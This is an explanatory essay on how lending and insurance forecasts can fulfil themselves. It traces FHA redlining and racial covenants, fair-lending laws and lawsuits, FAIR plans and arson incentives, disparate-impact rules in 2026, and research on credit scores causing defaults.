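If an appraiser expects a mixed neighborhood to lose value and refuses to insure a mortgage there, the buyer may still find a loan, but probably on worse terms. In 1938 an attorney in Greensboro, North Carolina, and his wife borrowed $6,000 with FHA insurance to build a house in a new subdivision. They had 20 years to repay it at 5% interest, or about $40 a month. With only 10 years at the same rate, they would have paid about $64 a month.

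A bank that disagreed with the FHA's forecast could not simply offer the same terms on an uninsured loan. Gordon found that the FHA had persuaded every federal bank regulator and all 48 state legislatures to exempt the loans it insured from their usual safety rules. Uninsured loans still had to meet those rules.

A family that can afford $40 a month but not $64 has to buy elsewhere. Prices in the neighborhood fall because there are fewer buyers and each can borrow less. Owners then spend less on repairs, which lowers prices further, as in the proposed explanation for the decline of HOLC's red areas. When the FHA next rates the neighborhood, prices and the condition of the houses both seem to confirm the forecast.

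The FHA revised its forecasts by updating its neighborhood assessments with its own insurance records and block-by-block data from each new census, as Fishback and colleagues describe. But in areas where it had refused to insure mortgages, its records couldn't show whether borrowers would have repaid. The census could show that an area had declined, but not whether the lack of insurance had contributed.

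A refusal could also influence lenders who were not seeking insurance. In January 1937 a Baltimore lender wrote that the FHA's decision on one property "gives us a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties" on the block, and that other institutions in the city did the same. This is direct evidence that private lenders acted on the forecast, although it comes from one lender writing in the FHA's own magazine.

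The agency knew that loan terms affect the risk of default. One objective in its 1938 manual was to replace "more hazardous methods of mortgage financing" with single loans that borrowers could pay off steadily. The manual warned that heavy payments can make foreclosure almost inevitable in hard times. By refusing insurance, the FHA left borrowers in excluded areas with the kind of financing it considered dangerous. The effect on loan terms is well documented, but the later steps, especially the effect on upkeep, are mostly inferred.

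### Building neighborhoods to fit the forecast

The FHA also shaped new neighborhoods so that they would turn out the way it predicted. An undeveloped subdivision had no track record, and under the 1938 manual most would not qualify for insurance unless the developer met conditions that could include paved streets, utilities and restrictive covenants on every lot. A covenant is a clause in a deed that limits what later owners may do with the property. Many covenants dealt with building types, but others with race. The 1936 manual's examples of effective restrictions, listed in Trinity College's *FHA Underwriting Manual*, include a ban on the occupancy of properties "except by the race for which they were intended".

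Developers had a strong incentive to comply. The FHA often approved a whole development in advance, and the developer could then advertise that buyers would qualify for insured mortgages.

If an appraiser thinks a subdivision has a 50% chance of racial change over the next 25 years, a forecast of "no change" is as likely to be wrong as right. If a covenant cuts that chance to 5%, the same forecast will be right 19 times out of 20. This is an example of steering, because the forecast improves by keeping Black families out, not by understanding neighborhoods better.

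The FHA was trying to protect its insurance fund and was not rewarded for accurate forecasts, but its manual favored predictable neighborhoods. It recommended houses of similar age and residents of the same social and racial class. It also allowed a higher rating for a partly built neighborhood once its character was established, "as a result of certainty" that had been lacking before. A stable neighborhood could still fail to qualify if its houses were of poor quality or its residents had low incomes.

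Fishback and colleagues found an exception in Morgan Park, a Baltimore neighborhood that Morgan College, a historically Black institution, had developed for Black residents from about 1916. Its covenants barred white residents. A stream bordered it on three sides, and its streets deliberately did not connect with those of the white neighborhood next to it. Many residents were professors, and W. E. B. Du Bois lived there. By 1940, 11 of its 26 Black homeowners had FHA-insured loans.

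Fishback and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the FHA insured these homes. But the decision fits the manual's preference for segregated neighborhoods that were unlikely to change. Few other Black families could benefit from this preference, because white developers had built almost no new housing for them.

Appraisers also had to mark down older neighborhoods with narrow streets and closely packed houses, partly because "new and more attractive competing neighborhoods may be developed". The FHA was helping to finance that competition, since 68% of the homes whose mortgages it had insured by the end of 1940 were newly built. Its forecasts for these older areas would therefore have been partly self-fulfilling even if it had ignored race.

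It is unclear how many racial covenants the FHA was responsible for. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), the economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that such covenants had become much more common. He suspected that the white families who used FHA insurance had previously lived in areas with far fewer restrictions, but conceded that there was "little definite knowledge" about this. Developers had also used racial covenants long before the agency existed, and some would presumably have continued without it.

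### Who got the loans

The FHA destroyed its records of where it had insured loans, so Fishback and colleagues reconstructed them from county land records. They collected data on more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria (Illinois) and Greensboro. The data cover the loans HOLC made from 1933 to 1936 and those the FHA insured from 1935 to April 1940. They looked up the borrowers' race in the census.

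| City | FHA-insured loans | Black borrowers identified among them | Black share of HOLC borrowers | Black share of homeowners, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 3,540 | 25 | about 10% | 4% |
| Peoria | 556 | 0 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Greensboro | 238 | 1 | 21.5% | 22.9% |

The true numbers of Black borrowers with FHA insurance may be slightly higher, because the researchers could match only 66 to 78% of FHA borrowers to the census. This would hardly affect the finding for Greensboro, where about 36 of the roughly 157 matched borrowers would have been Black if the group had the same racial makeup as the city's homeowners. In Baltimore, about 2% of Black owner-occupants had FHA loans, compared with 8% of white owner-occupants.

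One map of Greensboro in the FHA's archives has an unexplained red pencil line that divides the city roughly in half. Nearly every loan the FHA insured there was on one side of the line.

In 1935 and 1936, the FHA was already insuring very few mortgages in the areas that HOLC's maps of these cities marked red in 1937 and 1938, so it did not get this pattern from the maps. It also had its own data. In January 1935 it published a 200-page study of all 1,167 blocks in Peoria, which tested whether such data could help it rate neighborhoods for risk.

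The loan counts do not show how much of the exclusion resulted from the racial forecast. The typical FHA borrower was well off, with a house worth more than about 78% of owner-occupied homes in the same city. Since few Black families could afford such a house, a rule based only on income and new construction would also have excluded most of them. Land records list the loans that lenders made but not the applications that the FHA rejected, so researchers can't compare Black and white applicants with similar incomes. Some of the contrast with HOLC also comes from the agencies' different tasks, since HOLC refinanced mortgages in older neighborhoods while the FHA promoted new construction in the suburbs.

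Katherine Thomas, Wenfei Xu and two colleagues published the first national figures in *Nature* in July 2026. They digitized more than 100,000 mortgage records from 38 states and matched them to the census. UC Santa Barbara's *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US* reports that Black borrowers received 2% of FHA loans between 1935 and 1947, although Black people made up 10% of the population. They received 5% of the loans backed by the Veterans Administration (VA), although 10% of veterans were Black.

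The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison. In 1940, Black households were 10% of the population but about 4.5% of homeowners. They received a fifth of their share of FHA loans based on population, and a little under half based on homeownership. The homeowner comparison can understate the exclusion, because people who could not get a mortgage were less likely to become homeowners. The records came from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation Mortgage Company, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Research Finds Historical Racial Inequities in Federal Mortgage Lending* (2026). This federal company bought mortgages, and the ones it handled may not have been typical.

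Foreign-born residents fared much better. Nationally, they were just over 9% of the population and received 10% of FHA loans. But in the three cities, Fishback and colleagues found that FHA borrowers were more likely than other homeowners to have been born in the United States. The national figures suggest that being foreign-born was not a general barrier to FHA loans, even though the manual warned about incompatible "social" groups as well as racial ones.

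### Ownership and home values

Counts of borrowers show whom the FHA served, but not how its choices changed the housing market. To estimate this effect, *The Impact of Federal Housing Policies on Racial Inequality* (Ali, 2023) compares counties where the FHA insured many mortgages per resident with counties where it insured few, and tests whether the gaps between Black and white households grew more in the first group between 1930 and 1940.

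The racial gap in home values did grow more where the FHA insured more. In Ali's direct comparison, the coefficient linking the logarithm of FHA insurance to the logarithm of Black home values, relative to white ones, is −0.036. A doubling of insurance therefore widened the gap by about 0.036 × ln 2, or 2.5%. A second method gives 3.7%. The homeownership gap widened by 0.8 percentage points per doubling in the direct comparison. The second method's estimate is half that and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Ali concludes that the effect on ownership was negligible.

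Counties with more FHA insurance may have differed in other ways, so the second method uses the distance from each county to the FHA office that handled its applications. Counties near an office got more insurance because paperwork and inspections were easier. Ali assumes that distance affected racial gaps only through its effect on insurance.

This assumption is doubtful. About two thirds of the offices were in their state's most populous county, and big cities also attracted many Black migrants in this period. Counties near the offices were already more segregated in 1880. When Ali left out the counties that had an office, distance no longer predicted how much insurance a county got per resident. The 3.7% estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing big cities with everywhere else, and it falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

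A twofold difference in FHA activity between counties is also modest. Ali's 2022 paper compared a county at the 75th percentile of FHA activity with one at the 25th. The gap in home values widened by 10 to 12% more in the county with more FHA activity by 1940, and by 11 to 37% more by 1970. Ali considers the later estimates less reliable because they exclude loans that the FHA and VA backed after 1939.

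The FHA could have widened the racial gap in home values, but not the gap in ownership, by helping white families move to the suburbs. Ali found suggestive evidence that white households, but not Black ones, were more likely to leave central cities for the suburbs where the FHA was more active. Black households that stayed in those cities were more likely to own their homes. Perhaps they bought houses that white families left, while those families bought newer, more expensive ones. The average values of Black-owned and white-owned homes could then have diverged even if no house lost value.

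But Ali also found that in counties where the FHA was more active, central-city homes were worth relatively less by 1940 and suburban homes relatively more. The agency's forecast would produce this pattern if it were self-fulfilling. Ali's results cannot show how much of the difference came from refusing insurance in the city and how much from subsidizing competing homes in the suburbs.

### Was the forecast right?

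House prices fell in neighborhoods that changed from white to Black. *Racial Segregation in Housing Markets and the Erosion of Black Wealth* (Akbar, Li and colleagues, 2019) followed individual addresses in American cities before the Second World War. The first Black families to buy on a mostly white block paid a 28% premium. As the block became majority Black, their homes lost 10% of their original value. Fishback and colleagues take this as evidence that the FHA was right about prices, given the racial tensions of the time. They add that the agency probably made the declines worse, but such declines began long before it existed.

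In the same research, white owners who sold to the first Black buyers did well, which contradicts the idea that a Black family's arrival immediately made a block less valuable. Over a decade, rents rose by about 50% on blocks that went from all white to majority Black. If a house's rent rises by half while its price falls by 10%, the price per dollar of rent drops by 40%. This is only a rough guide, because the rented and owner-occupied homes were different houses. People were clearly still willing to pay to live on these blocks. Buyers may have paid less for the houses because they had trouble borrowing, because crowding had worn the houses out, or because they expected prices to keep falling.

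The high rents were partly a product of segregation. Covenants and hostile neighbors kept Black families out of most of the city, and landlords could charge more in the few areas left to them. The FHA helped maintain these conditions by encouraging covenants in new suburbs.

So the forecast could be accurate without justifying the rule. It was accurate in a market where many white buyers and the largest source of cheap credit avoided mixed neighborhoods. To judge the rule, we would need to know what would have happened if the FHA had insured mortgages there. Prices might have held up, and a forecast of stability would also have come true, as in the redlining example with two fixed points. Or white buyers might have left anyway and prices might have fallen almost as far. Price declines from before 1934 make it unlikely that insurance alone would have prevented every loss, but we can't tell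 from them how much smaller the losses would have been.

A small lender could reasonably have taken the decline as given, because one more loan would not have changed a neighborhood's prospects. But the FHA's decisions affected thousands of buyers and guided other lenders, so the agency had to consider its own effect on prices to judge whether a loan was sound.

A fall in a house's price also need not cost a mortgage insurer anything. Suppose a buyer pays $5,000 for a house, with $1,000 down and a $4,000 loan. If the house loses 10% of its value, it is still worth $4,500. Even if the borrower defaults right away, selling the house can cover the loan as long as foreclosure costs less than $500. A lender who expects prices to fall can ask for a larger down payment or faster repayment instead of refusing the loan.

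Savings and loan associations, the local lenders that had been the main source of long-term mortgages repaid in installments, mostly avoided the FHA, which they saw as competition. According to Fishback and colleagues, the associations' leaders in the 1930s shared all of the FHA's prejudices about race and property values. But the associations kept lending to both Black and white borrowers, including in areas that the FHA excluded, and adjusted the down payment and length of the loan to the risk. In their 1938 text on the industry, Bodfish and Theobald maintained that lenders could make an "economically sound" loan on virtually any property this way.

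This is good evidence that the FHA's forecast did not require it to refuse whole neighborhoods. The associations held much the same view of the future and still found a way to lend. Their loans also showed whether borrowers in excluded areas repaid, a comparison the FHA lacked. But Fishback and colleagues establish only that these lenders stayed, not how often their borrowers defaulted. Shorter loans also meant higher monthly payments, which can themselves cause defaults, so even a high default rate would not prove that the FHA was right. Fishback and colleagues also point out that it is hard to know whether a new national insurer could have been as flexible as a local association.

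Researchers still cannot say how much of the decline in excluded neighborhoods the FHA caused. Almost none of its neighborhood rating maps survive. A study of Chicago, the main exception, found that the FHA's ratings explained later home values, ownership and segregation better than HOLC's did, but it covers only one city. Ali is now working with others on a much larger set of federally insured mortgages, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. Equitable Growth's *The Distribution of Federally-Insured Mortgages* (2025) describes a project that will extend the loan records to 1975 and test whether federal insurance sped up white flight. Such records can show where the insured money went and how neighborhoods changed afterward, but they won't include the mortgages the FHA refused to insure or show how many of those borrowers would have repaid on the terms it offered elsewhere.

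## Laws written to undo redlining

Between 1968 and 1977, Congress passed four laws that target different points in the redlining loop, from the lender's forecast to the lack of repayment records for people the lender refuses.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 restrict what a lender may base its forecast on. The 1968 act bans racial and other discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes, and the 1974 act bans it in every kind of credit. According to *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026), it was unclear before the 1970s whether federal law stopped lenders from judging borrowers by the race of their neighbors, but by 1980 it clearly did. Lenders could still refuse a loan on a house because prices on its street had been falling for years, and earlier refusals may have caused part of that fall.

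The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes lending patterns public. The data now cover nearly all mortgage applications, including the applicant's race and income and the lender's decision. Anyone can check whether a bank turns down most applicants from one part of a city. If it does, the bank can reply that those applicants were riskier, and the public data can't settle the matter because they don't show whether borrowers repaid.

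The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages federally insured banks to serve all the communities where they operate, including poorer areas, as far as safe banking allows. Of the four laws, it does the most to produce the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender in the earlier example now lends on ordinary terms to 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 300 it refused. Its model predicted a 20% default risk for them, but their true risk is 8%, so it should see about 8 defaults instead of 20. If the model were right and the borrowers defaulted independently, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance of 8 or fewer defaults, so the lender would have good reason to correct the model.

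A law that binds many banks at once is also more likely than one bank's loans to move a neighborhood from the bad fixed point to the good one. However, this act does not cover mortgage companies that take no deposits.

The gaps at HOLC's boundaries began to shrink after 1970. The Chicago Fed's *New Data on Thousands of U.S. Neighborhoods Shows Direct Impact of Redlining* (2022) calls this timing telling, but Congress passed all four laws within a decade and the census is taken only once a decade, so the timing can't show which laws helped, or whether any did. Lawsuits provide better evidence because they affected particular banks in particular years.

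### What lawsuits changed

Maury and colleagues searched for fair-lending lawsuits against mortgage lenders from 1991 to 2023 and collected 39. The federal government brought 28 of them, cities brought seven, and four were private class actions. Eighteen concerned discriminatory pricing and 13 concerned redlining. Another seven alleged "reverse redlining", in which a lender targets Black or Hispanic neighborhoods with overpriced loans. Residents are no longer refused loans, but the high payments can still cause the defaults that a bad forecast predicts.

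The study compares how often sued banks and their competitors turned down Black and white applicants in the four years before and the four years after each suit. Banks that faced no suit refused Black applicants 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same income who wanted the same size of loan. At the sued banks, the gap was about 12 points before the suit and narrowed by 3.9 points afterward. The share of Black applications that ended in a loan rose by 3.2 points relative to white ones.

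The gap at the sued banks fluctuated before the suits. Compared with the gap at competitors, it was 2 points wider four years before the filing, 2 points narrower two years before, and 4 points wider in the last year before it. If the authorities tend to sue after an unusually bad year, some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. But in the second, third and fourth years after the filing, the gap was about 4 points narrower than at competitors, which a return to normal would not produce. That change is also bigger than the pooled estimate implies, so its exact size is uncertain. The gap narrowed after 21 of the 25 suits that Maury and colleagues could assess individually.

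The data also lack credit scores. Because the study measures changes, a constant difference in scores between Black and white applicants would not distort the results, but a change in who applies could. Settlements in redlining cases often require a bank to open branches and advertise in neighborhoods it had neglected, and the new applicants may be more or less creditworthy than the old ones. Maury and colleagues report circumstantial evidence that the additional loans went to creditworthy borrowers. As a proxy for creditworthiness, they use whether a bank could sell the loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored mortgage buyers with strict requirements. This suggests that the banks had been turning away people who would have repaid, though meeting a buyer's requirements does not guarantee repayment.

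Only about 0.3% of the lenders in the data faced one of these suits, but Maury and colleagues estimate that other lenders in the same metropolitan area reduced their denial rate for Black applicants by 1 percentage point. They also cite research by Ballew and Pears, who found that after federal fair-lending actions fell by 99% in 2017, banks charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher interest relative to others.

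In the 2010s the Justice Department sued large banks for alleged fraud in the FHA's mortgage insurance program and obtained more than $5 billion in settlements. Unlike fair-lending suits, which make it riskier to refuse a loan, these suits made it riskier to lend and drove lenders away. Frame, Gerardi and colleagues (2025), in *Government Litigation Risk and the Decline in Low-Income Mortgage Lending*, found that the sued banks and their peers abruptly left the program. FHA lending fell by 20% in the areas most exposed to their exit, with no improvement in default rates.

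### Insurance worth more than the building

Fire insurers redlined too. A federal panel reported in January 1968 that nearly 30% of residents in high-poverty neighborhoods had too little insurance because they had trouble getting it. An insurance agent told the panel about "redline districts" where companies refused to write policies. Mortgages are hard to get without insurance, so the refusals could contribute to the decline that insurers feared.

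Congress responded that year by authorizing Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which covered owners whom private insurers had turned down. Twenty-six states had one by 1970. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the plans sped up the destruction of the neighborhoods they were supposed to save.

Federal guidelines barred the plans from considering "environmental hazards" that an owner couldn't control, such as crime or a high risk of fire nearby. In Illinois the plan rejected only 1% of applicants. All property insurers in a state usually shared the losses, so each company had little reason to press for more careful checks. And many plans paid the cost of replacing a building, minus depreciation, which in a declining neighborhood was often more than the building would sell for.

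Ellen and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of a landlord. Rent after maintenance starts at p₀ a year and shrinks at a rate δ as the building ages, while taxes and mortgage payments stay at f. The landlord walks away when the rent no longer covers these costs, at time

t* = ln(p₀/f) / δ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₀ is $5,000, f is $3,000 and δ is 10% a year. The landlord will abandon the building after about five years. Until then it will earn about $4,700 in total, ignoring interest, so that is all it is worth to him. If a FAIR policy would pay $20,000 after a fire, he is better off if the building burns down now. He can make a fire more likely without setting it himself, by no longer repairing the wiring and by leaving the doors unlocked.

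An identical building in a better neighborhood, with a starting rent of $9,000, would earn about $27,000 over eleven years, so its owner would lose money by trading it for the same $20,000. The policy is dangerous only in the worse neighborhood, but the plan's staff were not allowed to consider the neighborhood.

No systematic records of FAIR policies survive, so Ellen and colleagues used city directories from 1940 and 1967 to find where insurers had closed their offices in 26 large cities. They assumed that owners in those areas would later turn to FAIR plans. They compared these areas with others in the same city that had kept their insurers, then checked how that difference varied between states with early FAIR plans and states without them.

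In the FAIR states, areas that insurers had abandoned lost an extra 313 prewar housing units per census tract, or about 30% of the average stock in 1950. Nearly 90% of the effect had appeared by 1980, when reforms tightened the plans. The losses were in rental and multifamily buildings, with no clear effect on owner-occupied homes, whose owners would have had to burn down their own homes. The Black share of residents rose by 8.6 percentage points. Cities in FAIR states also had 32% more building fires after 1968 than otherwise expected. Ellen and colleagues repeated the housing analysis with law firms instead of insurers and found no effect, so a general flight of businesses probably doesn't explain the result.

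In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs, had found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson. Other writers blamed the fires on cuts to fire protection. Ellen and colleagues have a much better comparison than anyone had in 1978, but it relies on a small group, the 4% of their tracts that were in non-FAIR states and that insurers had left.

In that small group, the tracts that insurers had left lost prewar housing at about the same rate as those that kept their insurers. If withdrawal alone were enough to make the insurers' forecast come true, the tracts they left should have lost more. Perhaps owners bought insurance from offices farther away, or the withdrawal did damage other than the loss of buildings. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every refusal based on a gloomy forecast makes it come true.

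The FAIR plans stopped insurers from acting on their forecast of decline but gave landlords a reason to cause that decline. An insurer who had left the South Bronx in 1965 could have cited the ruins ten years later as proof of good judgment. The forecast had also discouraged overinsurance, because an insurer who expects a building to lose value will not insure it for four times its value. Banning the use of the forecast removed that protection along with the unfair refusals.

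The ban may not have done the damage alone, because the study can't separate its effect from those of the shared losses and the excessive payouts, and the reforms of 1980 changed several things at once. In the example, limiting the payout to $4,700 would remove the landlord's profit from a fire even if the insurer had to ignore the neighborhood. Ellen and colleagues likewise suggest that the plans might have avoided much of the harm if they had capped payouts at market value and let insurers consider genuine fire risks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less prone to this problem because lenders may still consider income and debts, and they lose money on a bad loan unless they have sold it.

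### The rules at the end of 2026

A lender that refuses every mortgage under $100,000 applies the same rule to all applicants, but it excludes most homes in neighborhoods where earlier refusals drove prices down. Lawyers call this unequal result "disparate impact". Where the law recognizes such claims, a lender can be liable for the policy without intending to discriminate, unless it has a legitimate business reason. These claims matter for feedback loops because a model that never uses race can still rely on prices, vacancies or loan histories that past discrimination helped shape.

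Intentional discrimination in lending is still illegal, but federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability. An executive order told them to eliminate it as far as possible, as Harrold reports in *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and forbids lenders to use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the regulator had never taken this position on disparate impact in nearly 50 years.

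The courts may disagree with the agency. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

Mortgage applicants have another route, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. In 2015, the Supreme Court held in a Texas housing case that the act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its regulations on such claims. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), the proposal would leave the standards entirely to the courts. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule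 by early December. Even if it does, the 2015 ruling will stand. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card can't use the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's rule matters more to them.

States are diverging from the federal government. In September, 14 state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that civil rights protections in housing and lending remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a broad disparate-impact rule in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop it (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

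Some of the data that could reveal unequal lending are also becoming unavailable. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped prices and reasons for denial from what lenders must report on small-business loans. HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their housing discrimination data with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, for the first time since its annual reports began in 1996. The alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints handled by private groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 a year earlier. But most of the private groups had cut services after the administration tried to defund them, and some had closed for a time, so the drop is poor evidence that discrimination became rarer.

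Banks' obligations under the Community Reinvestment Act still follow rules from 1995, because litigation blocked a 2023 revision. On July 31, 2026, two of the three federal bank regulators, without the Federal Reserve, proposed keeping the rules' basic structure but raising the size thresholds that determine how they evaluate each bank. According to Covington's *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026), this could move hundreds of banks into a different size class.

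## Credit scores and the defaults they cause

Fair-lending laws still let lenders judge applicants by their credit records. American lenders mostly do this with a credit score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to default. Lenders tell three private credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) what each customer owes and whether they pay on time. A proprietary formula turns each person's record into a score, usually between 300 and 850, and safer borrowers score higher. The average score from FICO, the best-known developer, was 714 in spring 2026, and a record 48.1% of consumers scored 750 or higher, according to Mortgage Professional America's *What falling FICO scores mean for the mortgage industry*.

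*Credit Scores* (2024) dates the first credit score to 1958, but the FICO score appeared in 1989 and its main competitor, VantageScore, in 2006. These scores gave lenders a standard measure of risk for most borrowers in the country. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) attributes more than 65% of the variation in scores to payment history and outstanding debt. The rest comes from the age of a person's accounts, new accounts, the types of credit used and "hard inquiries", which are records of lenders checking the person's report after an application.

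HOLC graded most neighborhoods once, so researchers have to compare places that may have differed from the start. A person's credit score changes often, occasionally for reasons unrelated to their finances. Economists have used these unrelated changes to test whether a lower score by itself causes default.

### How a lower score can lead to default

A lower score can raise a borrower's interest rate. Johnson, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *FinTech Lending with LowTech Pricing*, found that online lenders charge 45% higher rates to borrowers with scores below the "prime" range, although rates within each range respond little to actual default risk. If a prime borrower pays 12% on a three-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment is about $332. A 45% higher rate, 17.4%, raises it to about $359. The extra cost, about $950 over three years, will push only people with very tight budgets into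 default.

Refusals and lower credit limits can do more damage. Suppose a bank cuts someone's card limit, and the next month their car needs an $800 repair that no longer fits on the card. Without the car they miss work, and then they miss payments on existing loans. The bank that cut the limit may lose nothing, because the default can occur on another lender's loan. *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026) notes that scores also affect who gets housing and sometimes who gets a job, and a person without a job is less able to repay.

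A low score can also lead to a lower one. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using 50% of it. If the bank cuts the limit to $1,250, they are using 80%, which counts as riskier in the scoring formula even though they haven't borrowed more. People refused by one lender often apply to others, and each application adds an inquiry, which can lower the score again. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, found that groups with lower scores have smaller balances and more inquiries, and use a larger share of their credit limits. This is consistent with the loop, but people who are short of money would apply more often and use more of their limits even without it.

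The law review article *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* argues that even accurate scores can shift more and more risk onto economically vulnerable borrowers. The correct 10% forecast in the first loan example did similar harm.

Ordinary score changes can't show how much a lower credit score itself adds to defaults. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) finds that people who fall 90 days behind on a debt lose about 100 points and, five years later, still score about 40 points below similar people who kept paying. But many of them fell behind because they lost a job or got sick, which could also explain their later defaults. To isolate the score's effect, researchers need cases where the score falls while everything else stays the same.

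### The fourteen-day rule

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found such a change in a rule for counting inquiries. People who compare loan offers generate several inquiries in a short time, and the rule counts all inquiries within 14 days as one. Suppose two people each apply to two lenders. One makes the second application just inside the 14 days and the other just outside. Their credit reports contain the same two inquiries, but the formula counts one for the first person and two for the second. The second person has a lower score, although a lender who read the full reports would have no new reason to worry about that person.

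An additional counted inquiry lowers the score by five points on average. Duarte and Fonseca compared defaults over two years among people just on either side of the cutoff. The extra inquiry had no effect on the default rate of people with clean records, but raised it by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had derogatory marks, such as a debt in collection.

The difference between the two groups makes sense. Someone with a clean record can usually find another lender on similar terms, so five points rarely matter. Someone with past defaults has fewer lenders to choose from, less money to fall back on, and is more likely to have a score near a lender's minimum.

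The size of the effect is more surprising. Most people who lose five points will get the same loan at nearly the same price, so a few people must account for most of the extra defaults. If the drop put one in ten borrowers whose scores fell below a lender's cutoff, refusal would have to raise their risk of default by 32 percentage points to produce an average increase of 3.2 percentage points. This is possible if a refusal sets off a chain of missed payments, but it is a large effect for one lost loan, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

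Duarte and Fonseca conclude that among people with derogatory marks, "at least 13 percent" of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in this group with a score of 560 default 20 percentage points more often than those with a score of 620. At least 2.6 of those points would exist because lenders and others treat people with lower scores worse, and the rest, at most 17.4 points, would reflect the differences between borrowers that the score is supposed to detect. The figure does not mean that low scores cause 13% of all defaults, or that 13% of people with low scores default because of them.

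The 13% figure is also a cautious minimum. If 3.2 percentage points were 13% of the difference in default rates between borrowers five score points apart, the full difference would be about 25 percentage points. The default rate would then go from 0 to 100% within 20 score points, which is implausibly steep. Taken at face value, the 3.2-percentage-point estimate implies a self-fulfilling share well above 13%.

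Even a precise estimate of this share would omit part of the effect of credit reporting. The two groups have the same marks on their reports, so comparing them can't measure the effect of lenders refusing applicants because of an old default on the report. If such refusals also cause defaults, the full feedback effect is larger than the effect of the score alone.

### Larger and smaller estimates

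Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth estimated a much larger effect in an online lending marketplace. They used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave borrowers of similar risk different scores. A FICO score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76%, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate even if underlying record*. A reduction of that size would lower a 10% default rate to 2.4%.

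The two estimates use different units, which exaggerates the contrast. A standard deviation is many times larger than five points. If a standard deviation were 40 points among these borrowers, and 10% of them would otherwise have defaulted, the effect would be 7.6 percentage points, or 0.19 per score point. Duarte and Fonseca's estimate for people with damaged records is 0.64 per score point, about three times as much. But their estimate for people with clean records is zero, so an average over everyone would be much lower.

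The 76% figure comes from the spring of 2020, when millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic and the government sent out relief payments and let many borrowers pause their loans. A good score may have been unusually valuable when lenders were nervous. If the people whose scores rose also received more relief, some of the reduction in defaults would have come from the relief. The figure is therefore better evidence that scores can matter a great deal in a crisis than of how much they matter in ordinary years.

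Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, studied credit downgrades caused by changes in exchange rates. Banks in Peru grade each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss), and anyone can look up the grades. If a bank holding at least 20% of a person's debt gives a bad grade, the person's other banks have to adopt it. During the study period, 2001 to 2011, many Peruvians owed money in both soles and dollars. Consider a borrower who is far behind on a dollar loan from one bank, which makes up 19% of their debt, but up to date on a loan in soles from another. If the dollar strengthens enough, the bad loan reaches 20% of the debt and the good loan gets a bad grade too. A borrower whose bad loan is in soles and good loan is in dollars avoids the downgrade.

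Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers whose bad loans were just above 20% with those just below. The two groups looked alike beforehand, and the banks had enough information to see that the downgrade was due to luck. Yet borrowers above the line had over 30% less consumer debt after two years and over 35% less after three. They formed fewer relationships with new banks and had less unused credit. By the third year, they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a loan in judicial collection, which follows severe delinquency. That increase is about a fifth of the 13% average, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

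The borrowers tried to repair their records. Among those who already had a loan in judicial collection, the ones above the line were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off such a loan completely within a year. But over three years they were also 10 percentage points more likely to have a different loan enter collection. Perhaps paying off the worst debt used up money they needed for the others.

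Credit fell in the second and third years, after the grades had recovered, but not in the first year, when the grades were worse. Garmaise and Natividad take this as evidence that banks were reacting to the borrower's history. A bank has to set aside more money against a loan with a bad grade, but that cost had disappeared by the time lending fell.

The full size of the estimated drop in credit is hard to accept, though the evidence that credit fell is more convincing. The exchange rate calculation was an imperfect guide to whether a loan really exceeded 20%. Being above 20% by this calculation raised the chance of actually being above it by 13 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method, and worsened the average grade by less than a tenth of a step. Either the few people who were actually downgraded lost most of their credit, or the estimate that average debt fell by a third is too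 high.

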